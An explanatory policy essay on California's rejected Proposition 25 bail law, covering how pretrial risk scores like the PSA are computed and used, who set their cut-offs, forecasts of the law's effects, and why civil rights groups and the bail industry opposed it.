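# What voters' rejection of pretrial risk scores shows about public consent to AI decisions

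## How bail, risk scores and public consent work

Cash bail is money that an arrested person must post to leave jail before trial. In much of the United States, it determines whether a person waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts now also use a pretrial risk assessment tool, a formula that uses past cases to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court or face a new arrest if released. In 2018 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10, which would have abolished cash bail and given a central role to risk scores, the numbers or labels that these tools produce. Opponents forced a referendum, and in November 2020 voters rejected the law, listed on the ballot as Proposition 25, by 56.4% to 43.6%. Governments are now considering artificial intelligence (AI) for similarly serious decisions, and the California vote bears on what it would take for the public to have agreed to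 each one.

### From arrest to trial

California's pretrial process follows much the same order as other states'. Police may take someone they arrest to the county jail, where staff record the person's identity and charges (booking). Except for certain felonies, the state constitution gives arrested people a right to release before trial, and the sheriff can release some immediately on a promise to return. For many others, the quick way out is to pay bail. Each county's trial court adopts a bail schedule, which lists bail amounts by crime. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), the official analysis of that ballot measure, lists the Los Angeles amounts at the time as $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home.

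A defendant who has $20,000 can deposit it with the court and generally gets it back after coming to court as required. Defendants who can't afford that can pay a bail bond company a non-refundable fee, typically no more than 10% of the bail, or $2,000 for the accused forger. The company then promises to pay the court the full sum if the defendant disappears. Companies seldom have to pay, because they owe nothing if, for example, the defendant is back in custody within 180 days. In 2018 the industry wrote about $6 billion in bonds in California and collected about $560 million in fees.

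Anyone still in jail waits for arraignment, the first court appearance, where the court announces the charges and appoints a lawyer if the person needs one. The judge can then keep the person in jail, change the bail amount, or release them on their "own recognizance", which means on a promise to return. This kind of release sometimes comes with conditions such as check-ins or electronic monitoring.

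Preventive detention means holding people before trial because they are predicted to be dangerous or to flee, with no option to pay for release. California's constitution allows it only in limited cases, mostly violent ones, but judges could get the same result by setting bail higher than the person could pay. The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026) describes one such case. In January 2021 Gerald Kowalczyk, a disabled and homeless man, bought a $7 cheeseburger with a credit card he had found on the ground. He had more than 60 prior convictions and a long history of breaking release conditions, and he scored in the highest category on the risk assessment. A judge set bail at $75,000 and later revoked it. Kowalczyk spent six months in jail and pleaded no contest to a misdemeanor.

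In April 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *In re Kowalczyk* that judges may not set bail at an amount the defendant can show they cannot afford. Prosecutors who want someone held must show at a hearing that the case falls within the state constitution's no-bail categories. Cash bail therefore survives in California under tighter limits, though it is hard to say how much tighter. According to the opinion, a 2021 ruling had already required judges to consider ability to pay, and researchers at the UCLA School of Law found no evidence that it had reduced jail numbers or bail amounts.

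### How a risk score comes about

To build a risk assessment tool, researchers collect records of people whom courts released, note who missed hearings and who was arrested again, and look for facts in the files that are linked to those outcomes. They keep the best predictors and give each a number of points based on the strength of the link. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, whose work continues as Arnold Ventures, used this method to develop the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool, in 2013. According to *Smart Justice* (2025), the Center for Effective Public Policy's training slides for courts that use the PSA, the developers drew on 750,000 cases, tested hundreds of factors and checked the result on 500,000 new cases.

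The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal record. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). But criminal records can still bring racial disparities into the scores, as civil rights groups objected in 2020. Each factor can add points toward up to three separate outcomes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that helps courts adopt the tool, lists all nine factors in its *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

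| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
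| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) |
| Missed hearings, past two years | 2 (one), 4 (two or more) | 1 (one), 2 (two or more) | – |
| Missed hearing, longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The tool then converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6. For each score, the last two columns below give the share of people in the cases used to build the tool who missed no hearings and the share who had no new arrest.

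| Scaled score | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points | Missed no hearing | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 81% | 78% |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 73% | 68% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 69% | 55% |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 | 65% | 47% |

The third total becomes a yes-or-no warning, the violence flag, which goes up at four points.

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for stealing a motorcycle. He has an open shoplifting charge from the spring and missed one hearing in that case. He also has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, for which he spent ten days in jail. His record includes no violence.

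For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the open charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total of 4 converts to a scaled score of 4. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the open charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing. The total of 7 converts to a scaled score of 5. His ten days in jail add nothing because only sentences of 14 days or more count. For new violent arrest, he gets 1 point for the open charge and 1 for the conviction, which is too few for a flag. In the cases used to develop the tool, 73% of people with a failure-to-appear score of 4 missed no hearings, and 55% of people with a new-arrest score of 5 had no new arrest.

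The open shoplifting charge, still unproven, adds three of his seven new-arrest points, more than any other fact about him. His age adds two. The same project's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) uses a person's age on the day of arrest, not the day of the offense. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points and a scaled score of 4.

The PSA is a short formula that anyone can work by hand, not a machine-learning model of the kind now called AI. Such a model may contain billions of learned numbers, and no defendant could retrace its calculation by hand. Defense lawyers can check a PSA score against *PSA Scoring Grids*, a one-page grid from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The project's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts to calculate scores by hand, but only to avoid human error;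 the software adds up the same points. The PSA resembles AI in how it is used, because an official consults a prediction of what one person will do, calculated from what other people did.

The forecasts are better than chance but far from certain. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025), Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. In the lowest risk category, 90% of people appeared in court, compared with 48.5% in the highest. The tool was worse at predicting violence. Local results can also differ from national ones. In the national cases, 69% of people with a failure-to-appear score of 5 attended court, compared with 53% in Montana, according to the Montana courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026). All such checks are limited because researchers can observe only the people whom judges released, so nobody knows how the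 others would have behaved.

### Cut-offs and overrides

A score of 4 or 5 does not settle what should happen to a defendant. Somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the response becomes stricter. The data can't determine that choice, because it depends on how many missed hearings and new arrests a community will accept in return for leaving people free. Skog and Lacoe, in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, give the example of one jurisdiction that recommends no release for anyone whose likelihood of arrest exceeds 45%, which is about the invented defendant's likelihood, and another that would release people just above that line under intensive supervision.

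The developers drew a line of this kind themselves when they set the PSA's violence flag, which applies at a scaled violence score of 4 but not 3. In the cases behind the PSA, 96% of people who scored 3 had no new violent arrest, compared with 95% of those who scored 4.

The cut-offs for the other two scores are local. Courts that use the PSA are supposed to write them into a release conditions matrix, a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. The invented defendant's scores of 4 and 5 put him in the third of four levels under the matrix of Tuolumne County (2024), which means criminal history checks and monthly check-ins. In neighboring Calaveras County, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the same scores in the second of three levels, with check-ins by phone. Both grids list the same national success rates. If he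 had been arrested after his 23rd birthday, Calaveras would have required little of him beyond answering reminders and obeying the law.

Neither grid has a box for detention. The project's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that detention depends on legal criteria and a hearing, so judges use the grid only after deciding on release. The guide says the grid is usually drawn up by judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police, and staff from the courts, jails, pretrial services and victim services. It doesn't list ordinary residents, though the project says elsewhere that the team reviewing results should include people affected by the system.

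At the time of Skog and Lacoe's study, San Francisco still used an older framework that could produce the result "Release Not Recommended". Judges sometimes departed from its recommendations. When it recommended release, they had not released the person by the first arraignment in 30% of cases, and when it recommended against release, they released the person in 27%. The Public Policy Institute of California, which found that 49 of the state's 58 counties used risk tools alongside bail, wants judges to state their reasons whenever they override a recommendation. Without those reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether the score, the judge or the local grid kept someone in jail.

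### Three kinds of legitimacy

Democratic legitimacy gives people subject to a decision reason to accept it as rightfully made, even when they disagree with it. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divides it into input legitimacy, which is trust that government responds to what the governed want, and output legitimacy, which is trust that its policies solve their common problems. In his view, policies that interfere with life, liberty or property need a stronger justification than others. Jail before trial is surely among the policies that need the strongest justification, since it takes liberty from people whom no court has convicted.

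Vivien Schmidt thought this pair left out what happens in between. In her 2013 article *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she proposed throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process of governing is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

Both were writing about the European Union, but the terms apply reasonably well to a county jail. A referendum on whether a bail law takes effect is a source of input legitimacy. A release system has output legitimacy if people return to court, few commit new crimes, and the jail holds no one unnecessarily. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether a defendant can see the answers that produced a score, correct a mistaken entry and hear the judge's reasons. The PSA's rules of use help by requiring every report to show the result for each factor.

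Scharpf denied that strength in one dimension of legitimacy could fully make up for weakness in another. Schmidt allowed more room for trade-offs between input and output, but thought that good throughput, meaning good procedure, wins a government little credit, while incompetent, corrupt or biased procedure casts doubt on everything else. On Schmidt's view, a risk-scoring tool could have voters' approval and keep court attendance high, yet still lose legitimacy if clerks often misread criminal records.

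### How a public can speak

A vote is the only channel of public consent that is binding. In California, a petition with enough signatures puts a new law on hold until voters decide on it, a procedure known as a veto referendum. Only citizens who register and return a ballot take part, and their votes count equally whether or not they have ever been jailed. They can only answer yes or no. Proposition 25 combined the end of cash bail with a new release process before arraignment and a changed one at arraignment, so a "no" could refer to any part. Scharpf also doubted that election campaigns are a good setting for a search for the truth. Still, the *Kowalczyk* court, quoted in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *California Court Upholds Constitutional Pretrial Decisions* (2026), noted that if voters want to strike a different balance between liberty and safety, "it remains in their power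 to do so."

Public comment is the written or spoken testimony that an agency must invite before it adopts a rule or tool. People can object to a particular factor or cut-off and explain why, which they cannot do on a ballot. The agency must listen but need not agree. Only people who heard about the proceeding take part, and they need either the time to comment or an organization to write for them. Schmidt's worry that business may have better access to consultation than unions or public interest groups therefore applies here.

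Researchers choose whom to survey, and a good sample includes people who never vote or attend hearings. An experiment within a survey can also vary one feature of a tool at a time to isolate its effect. But respondents may be giving an opinion on something they first heard of a minute earlier, in words somebody else chose, and nothing happens as a result. A survey can measure whether people regard a decision as legitimate, but it doesn't make the decision legitimate. People who have waited in jail for a trial are a small minority of any electorate, and a survey, unlike a ballot, can seek out enough of them to learn what they think.

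## California's Senate Bill 10: what the law handed to a score

Senator Robert Hertzberg, a Democrat from Los Angeles, introduced Senate Bill 10 on December 5, 2016. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California was one of the bill's sponsors, meaning outside groups that help shape and promote it. The Senate passed an early version by 26 votes to 11 in May 2017, but it then stalled in the Assembly for more than a year. According to ACLU of Northern California's *California Money Bail Reform Act of 2017*, Governor Jerry Brown and the state's chief justice had promised to work with legislators to finish a reform in 2018.

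### The rewrite of August 2018

Early versions of the bill also relied on risk scores, but under tighter conditions. *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, which Koepke wrote for the nonprofit Upturn and allied groups, lists several that later versions omitted. Tools had to distinguish people who deliberately avoided court from people who missed a hearing for other reasons. They also had to be equally accurate across racial groups and genders, and courts had to report the race and gender of the people they released and detained.

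Judges could order preventive detention only for people charged with violent or serious crimes. The Judicial Council of California (2017), which makes rules for the state's courts, raised concerns about that limit in a letter to the Assembly. It was also concerned about a requirement to report how often judges agreed with the pretrial agency's recommendations, because the requirement implied that judges should follow them.

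Hertzberg released a rewritten bill on August 16, 2018, that allowed prosecutors to seek preventive detention on much broader grounds, whatever the charge. The ACLU of California (2018) withdrew its sponsorship the same day and became neutral. It praised Hertzberg for ending the bail industry but said the bill lacked strong enough protections for defendants and the data needed to detect racial bias. On August 20 it opposed the bill outright, objecting to "an overly broad presumption of preventative detention."

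The Assembly amended the bill that day, suspended one of its own rules and passed the bill by 42 to 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB10* (2018). The Senate agreed by 26 to 12 on August 21, and Brown signed it a week later, 12 days after the rewrite became public. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)* counts 67 of 81 Democrats and one of 39 Republicans in favor. At most 38 of the 43 members who voted no were Republicans, so at least five were Democrats.

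### From booking to a detention hearing

The law was due to take effect on October 1, 2019. It would have required jails to release most people arrested for misdemeanors within 12 hours of booking, without a risk score. The exceptions included people accused of domestic violence or stalking and people who already had a criminal case open.

The law sent everyone else who was booked, including anyone accused of a felony, to Pretrial Assessment Services, an office that each county's court had to run itself or hire a public agency to run. The court could not hire an agency whose main job was making arrests and detaining people. Staff had 24 hours, or 36 with good cause, to run a risk assessment tool, collect the person's charge and criminal record, and decide what to do.

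Staff had to release a low-risk person before arraignment, without review by a judge. They could impose only the least restrictive conditions that would protect the public and bring the person back to court, and they could not charge for them. But a long list of exclusions took priority over the score. Staff could not release anyone who was arrested for a violent felony, was on probation under formal supervision, or had three or more warrants for missed hearings in the past year. A follow-up law that September expanded the list, according to the California State Association of Counties' *New Laws Impacting Counties*.

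For medium-risk people, staff followed a rule that each local court had to write. Courts could add exclusions to the state's list, but they could not exclude every medium-risk person.

Staff could not release high-risk people. Courts could choose to have judges review cases before arraignment, but those judges could not release high-risk people either. Arraignment is supposed to happen within 48 hours of arrest, but weekends and court holidays lengthen the wait. According to a University of California, Los Angeles report cited in *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (Harris and Lofstrom, 2020), waits of six days were not uncommon.

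At arraignment, the judge had to release every defendant, including those labeled high risk, unless the prosecutor asked for preventive detention. The law gave prosecutors five grounds for asking, including a violent charge, an open felony case and threats to a witness. A high score was not itself a ground, but a prosecutor could cite it under the fifth, a catch-all that required "substantial reason to believe" that no condition of release would be enough.

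A defendant in custody had to get a hearing, with a lawyer, within three court days. To order detention, the judge needed clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release would protect the public or bring the defendant back to court, and had to state reasons on the record. In some cases the judge had to presume that detention was necessary, though the defendant could try to rebut this. A violent felony charge triggered the presumption, as did a high-risk label combined with one of four other facts, such as a serious felony conviction in the past five years.

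Kenneth Humphrey, whose case had led an appeals court in 2018 to require judges to consider ability to pay bail, was accused of robbing an elderly neighbor of a few dollars and a bottle of cologne. Silicon Valley De-Bug, a community group that had worked for bail reform, argued in its *Letter of Opposition to California's False Bail Reform Bill (SB10)* that the law would probably have presumed his detention too. The law's text supports this, because robbery involves violence or the threat of it. The presumption would have come from the charge, and a low risk score would not have removed it.

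The hypothetical 22-year-old arrested for stealing a motorcycle had an open shoplifting case, which would have barred staff from releasing him whatever his score. If his county's judges reviewed cases before arraignment, one of them could have released him with a medium-risk label but not with a high-risk one, although his missed hearing would have counted against him. Otherwise, he would have gone home at arraignment unless the prosecutor sought detention, probably under the catch-all. A high-risk label could therefore have kept him in jail for a few extra days.

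### Who drew the lines

The statute did not settle whether his scores of 4 and 5 meant medium or high risk. It defined high risk as a "significant" level of risk, medium as "moderate" and low as "minimal", with no percentages. It also combined two risks, so a person could be high risk because they were likely to miss court, even if they were unlikely to commit a crime.

The Judicial Council was to keep a list of approved tools, and each court would choose one from it. A seven-member panel would then decide which scores counted as low, medium and high. The chief justice would appoint four experts in scoring risk tools, at least one of whom had to know about bias, and three judges or other judicial officers with expertise in criminal law. The law reserved no seats for defense lawyers, people who had been in jail or ordinary residents.

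Human Rights Watch warned in the opinion article *California's new money bail reform won't actually reform unjust system* (2018) that nothing stopped the courts from labeling 90% of people awaiting trial high risk. It pointed to the federal immigration agency, which had adjusted its risk tool to score every detainee as ineligible for release. The California law set no limit on the share of people who could be labeled high risk, but the label alone could hold someone only until arraignment. After that, a prosecutor had to ask for detention and a judge had to find grounds for it.

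When Californians voted in 2020, nobody had yet chosen the cut-offs. A "yes" would have approved their use without approving any particular one.

### The comments on the draft rules

The Judicial Council first drafted two rules, one on how courts should use scores and one on medium-risk people. It published them in late 2018 and invited comments until December 14. Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018), the invitation to comment, proposed that courts give a score "significant weight" but not treat it as decisive. It also proposed that judges bear in mind that scores describe groups and cannot predict what one person will do.

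Upturn responded with the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the AI Now Institute, a New York University center on race and law, and the Media Mobilizing Project. These groups opposed pretrial risk tools in general but also proposed detailed changes. Their main objection was that a tool estimates how likely people are to miss court or face a new arrest without help, while a judge must decide whether any condition of release would be enough before jailing someone. A person with a high score might come to court reliably after a text reminder. Koepke therefore argued that scores could help a court decide whom to release at once and whom to support, but not whom to detain.

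The groups also objected that the tools predict arrests rather than danger. The people most likely to be arrested for any offense are not those most likely to be arrested for violence, and arrests for minor and drug offenses partly depend on where police look for them.

The draft asked judges to consider whether research had raised questions about a tool's fairness to different groups. Koepke replied that this applied to every tool, for a mathematical reason. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in one group will be rearrested, compared with 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a tool correctly flags 60% of those who will be rearrested, and half of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group it flags 480 people, 240 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 600 who will not be rearrested. In the second group it flags 240 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 15% of the 800 who will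 not be rearrested. When rearrest rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot both make a flag indicate the same chance of rearrest in each group and have the same error rates in each. Which kind of fairness matters more is a political choice, and the draft left it to individual judges.

The groups also objected to missing definitions. They asked whether "substantial likelihood", the test for keeping a medium-risk person in jail before arraignment, meant a 5%, 20% or 50% chance. They said they could hardly comment on the medium-risk rule without knowing who would be medium risk, and suggested delaying it until the panel had set the risk levels. The draft barred local courts only from excluding "all or nearly all" medium-risk people from early release, and the groups wanted to cap exclusions at 25%.

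That December, Human Rights Watch warned in comments on the drafts that staff would gather information before arraignment, when poor defendants had no lawyer yet, so most of it would come from police, prosecutors and alleged victims. A wealthier person's lawyer could supply favorable facts. The organization also wanted courts to ignore arrests that led to no conviction. Between 2011 and 2015, California police made more than 250,000 felony arrests that never led to charges. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for a record of how each score was produced and a way for defendants to challenge it.

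The comments did not lead to a final rule. The referendum qualified for the ballot on January 16, 2019, which put the law on hold, and the Council suspended its work on the rules.

### Computer or judge?

In 2020 opponents told voters that the law would replace the right to bail with "an automated system of computer-generated predictive modeling." Supporters answered in the California Secretary of State's official guide that judges would decide and algorithms could not. Each claim was true at some stages of the process.

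| Stage | Role of the score | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Most misdemeanors, first 12 hours | None | The jail, which had to release |
| Low risk, before arraignment | Required release, unless an exclusion applied | Agency staff, without a judge |
| Medium risk, before arraignment | One factor among several | Agency staff under a local rule, or a judge where the court reviewed cases |
| High risk, before arraignment | Required detention | Nobody could order release |
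| Arraignment | One factor among several | A judge, who had to release unless the prosecutor sought detention |
| Detention hearing | Could help create a presumption of detention | A judge |

The Judicial Council's draft forbade agencies and courts to use a score as the sole basis for releasing or detaining anyone, except where two sections of the law required it. One section covered the release of low-risk people, and the other barred judges from releasing high-risk people before arraignment.

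On its public web page *SB 10*, the Judicial Council of California answered "No" to the question of whether an algorithm would decide who was eligible for release before trial, and added that "in every case the judicial officer can override the recommendation." This was true from arraignment onward, when judges made every decision to detain and had to justify it, but false for high-risk people in the days before arraignment.

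Supporters could fairly say that a staff investigation also contributed to the risk label. But the investigation had to include the tool's result, and the panel's cut-offs would turn that result into a label. Opponents were also misleading when they suggested that a computer would decide who stayed in jail until trial.

### Two forecasts

Harris and Lofstrom, researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California, used the state's 2015 arrest records, which covered 810,266 adults. They built five-year arrest histories and worked out whom the law would have released within 12 hours and whom it would have held for a risk score. They compared the results with release rates from 12 counties.

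They estimated that about 142,500 people booked for misdemeanors, or 39.6% of the total, would have left jail within 12 hours instead of after two days or more. About 3,000 people booked for felonies, who were getting out within hours, would have waited up to 36 hours for an assessment. All the faster releases in this forecast came from the 12-hour rule, which did not use scores. Voters who disliked algorithms could not keep that rule and reject the rest of the law.

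The researchers could check only five of the law's ten main exclusions in their data, so the true number of faster releases would probably have been smaller. They estimated that 311,800 people a year would need a risk assessment, but thought the number could be as high as 387,000. If legislators had required scores only for people booked for violent felonies, about 110,000 people a year would have needed one.

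The forecast was less favorable on race. Agencies would have held 49% of Black arrestees for assessment, compared with 37% of white and Latino arrestees and 36% of Asian Americans, mainly because police book Black people for felonies more often. Harris and Lofstrom also compared the share of booked people who left jail within about two days in 2015 with the share who would have left within 12 hours under the law. The second share was higher for Latinos (49.2% versus 38.0%) and Black people (35.9% versus 33.7%), nearly the same for white people, and lower for Asian Americans (47.4% versus 54.6%). The two shares cover different lengths of time, and the second leaves out everyone released after an assessment, so the lower share for Asian Americans does not show that more of them would have stayed in jail.

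The second forecast did include those releases. California Policy Lab's *Prop 25 Would Lead to More People Being Released Before Their Arraignments* (2020) covers all new jail bookings in San Francisco and Sonoma counties in 2017 and 2018. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the law's rules to each case, assuming everyone assessed as high risk would stay in custody until arraignment. The share of cases eligible for release before arraignment rose from 44% to 59% in San Francisco and from 63% to 66% in Sonoma.

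The share of Black defendants eligible would have risen from 35% to 53% in San Francisco and from 53% to 60% in Sonoma, but it would still have been lower than for white and Latino defendants. According to Courthouse News' *Study Finds People Will Spend Less Time in Jail* (2020), 64% of white and Latino defendants in San Francisco would have been eligible, as would 67% of white and 68% of Latino defendants in Sonoma. Black defendants more often had a high-risk score, an open case or a serious charge.

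People who had paid bail before arraignment in San Francisco would have spent an average of 17 more hours in custody, because many would not have qualified for early release. In Sonoma, where bail was far more common, the average increase for people released on bail was one hour.

Both forecasts stopped at arraignment, when the outcome would depend on whether prosecutors sought preventive detention. In both counties, more than 80% of the cases held until then met at least one of the grounds for seeking it. The California Policy Lab did not expect prosecutors to do so every time, but it could not estimate how often they would. As a result, nobody could tell voters whether the law would reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial, which was the ACLU's main doubt about it.

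## Why civil rights groups and the bail industry both opposed Proposition 25

Without a forecast that extended past arraignment, the law's opponents made their own predictions. Bail companies and sheriffs warned that too many people would go free, while Human Rights Watch and its allies expected judges to lock up more people. On August 14, 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) urged the Assembly to reject the bill, after supporting an earlier version. The bail companies' side filed its referendum on August 29, the day after Governor Brown signed the law.

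### Objections from the left

Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) lays out the objections that most critics on the left shared. One was that the scores rely on records created by police and courts. John Raphling, the organization's senior researcher on criminal justice, told Courthouse News that police stop, search and arrest Black and brown people more often, which gives them worse scores. He also worried that a score looks too scientific to argue with. "At least with judges you can challenge them," he said.

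Supporters mostly conceded the point about arrests. In an interview for *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* (White, 2020), Rob Bonta, the Assembly member who co-wrote the bill, agreed that the system had over-arrested and overcharged some communities. His remedy was Senate Bill 36, a 2019 law that requires a public study of each tool at least every three years, so that officials could find and fix racial disparities. But as Koepke had pointed out, no imperfect tool can be fair by every measure when arrest rates differ, so someone would still have to decide which disparities were acceptable.

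Tanja Heitman, Santa Barbara County's chief probation officer, thought the tools could reduce bias. She told KQED, for *Proposition 25 Would End Cash Bail*, that police in her county arrested youths of color 2.6 times as often as white youths, but that the two groups were released at the same rate where her staff used a risk tool. The gap returned when prosecutors chose the charges. Her example is encouraging, but it comes from one county's juvenile system, and she gave no release rates from before the tool.

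The critics' other main worry was judges' power to detain people before trial. Raphling argued that judges already set bail that they knew people could not pay, and that the new law would let them detain people without setting bail at all. Detention also pressures people to plead guilty. In the California counties that Human Rights Watch had studied, 70% to 90% of people accused of misdemeanors and low-level felonies pleaded guilty to get out before their first possible trial date. Phil Telfeyan, who directed the legal group Equal Justice Under Law, told White that the law reversed the presumption that people can go home before trial if they meet certain conditions.

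Bonta replied that judges take an oath and would have to meet a high burden before holding anyone. The law's rules for detention hearings partly support him, so Human Rights Watch exaggerated when it wrote that there were no meaningful due process constraints. Its claim that judges could choose detention in nearly every felony case was better supported, since most cases that the California Policy Lab expected agencies to hold until arraignment met a ground for seeking detention.

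Much then depended on how judges would use their discretion. Raphling told KQED that, in his research, judges who overrode a risk assessment overwhelmingly did so to lock people up. Insha Rahman of the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group, also expected judges to lean toward detention. But San Francisco's judges had departed from recommendations about equally often in both directions.

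Critics also objected to the money for county probation departments, which supervise people under court orders. Human Rights Watch wrote that the law required these departments to run the risk tools. The law actually let courts use their own staff, but a court could turn down a qualified local agency only after finding it unwilling or unable to do the work. Probation departments fit the law's definition of a qualified agency, which was one with experience in supervising offenders and employing peace officers. The law also sent them the money for supervising released people and based each county's share partly on its arrest rate, so a county whose police arrested more people could have received more money to supervise them.

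Heitman argued that people who keep their jobs and family ties while awaiting trial make communities safer. Raphling pointed out that Heitman's profession stood to gain power and funding. In Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020), 23 groups in the JusticeLA coalition jointly wrote that giving law enforcement more money and power in exchange for ending cash bail was "not a deal we are willing to make." The groups included the union of Los Angeles County's public defenders. They wanted to limit pretrial jail to people accused of the most serious crimes and proven to be a threat to someone, and they wanted community groups rather than law enforcement to help everyone else get to court.

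### How reform groups turned against the tools

Three years before the vote, many defense lawyers favored risk tools. On May 10, 2017, five defenders' organizations endorsed them in the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They argued that the existing system was unfair because courts set higher bail for Black people than for white people and were less likely to release them on a promise to return. The groups wrote that the tools might not fix racial bias, but that this worry should not deter courts from using them. The revised *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) dropped that line but kept the advice that concerns about bias should guide how courts use and monitor the tools.

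In July 2018, more than 100 groups signed a statement against adopting pretrial risk assessment tools as a substitute for ending cash bail. The sponsors announced it in *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, published by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. About two weeks later, California's rewritten bail bill became public.

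The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had developed the PSA, replied on July 31 that the groups misunderstood the tools. It wrote that risk assessments do not replace a judge's discretion and only provide information that courts "can choose to consider — or not." It agreed that the tools should be transparent, that communities should have a say in how courts use them, and that independent researchers should check them regularly. Its description of the tools fits the PSA as designed but not the California law, which would have barred anyone from releasing a high-risk person before arraignment.

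The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore nonprofit that had promoted risk tools as a replacement for cash bail, reversed its position nine months before the California vote. Its staff wrote "We were wrong" in *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). The institute had helped the tools spread to most states and was among those who urged New Jersey to adopt one in 2014, according to Simonite's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (2020).

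The institute had expected the tools to persuade judges to release more people by showing them that most do well on release. Some places that followed its advice released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. It concluded that success depended on local officials' commitment to jailing fewer people, not on a tool. It also admitted that about three years earlier it had heard objections from civil rights groups and people who had been through the system, and had not really listened. It had already opposed using scores to decide whom to detain, and it now opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring.

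The institute gave no figures for the places it had advised, so readers could not check its account of them, but some of its arguments can be tested. Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), published in the month of the vote, objects that the tools call people risky even when they are likely to succeed. The PSA's own figures support this, since most people missed no hearings even in its highest-risk category for missing court.

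The institute still opposed bail, along with fees for supervision. By 2020, some supporters of Proposition 25 also had doubts about the tools. Sam Lewis led the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, a group that supports people leaving prison. He told White that he would prefer a system with no assessment tool, but he supported the measure because reformers needed something to build on.

### What judges did with recommendations in Kentucky

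Kentucky offered evidence on what happens when judges can override a risk tool's recommendation. Its courts have used such a tool since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in use from March 2011, which had 12 yes-or-no questions. Defendants got 7 points if they were charged while another case was open, 2 if they had no verified address in the area for the past year, and 1 if they had no verified means of support. Unlike the PSA, the tool therefore counted poverty directly. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the risk level but not the total.

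In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk people, but made no recommendation for high-risk people. The tool's formula stayed the same, so researchers could compare how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. In the months just before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges set no money bail in only 32% of those.

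*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) covers about 142,000 cases. The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the shares were about equal, at 31% and 30%. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

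When Albright allowed for differences between judges, the extra gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a typical judge treated two defendants with the same score differently. Judges with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, whatever the defendant's race. For every 10-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given elected judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but the data don't show why judges differed.

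The 2024 paper found an overall rise of 50% in lenient decisions for cases near the cut-off. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a revised version, attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself. The law also required judges to look at the risk label, which they had done in only about 80% of cases, and this accounts for some of the change. The revision leaves the racial comparison out of its abstract and section list, so the finding about race has less support than the finding that recommendations change judges' decisions.

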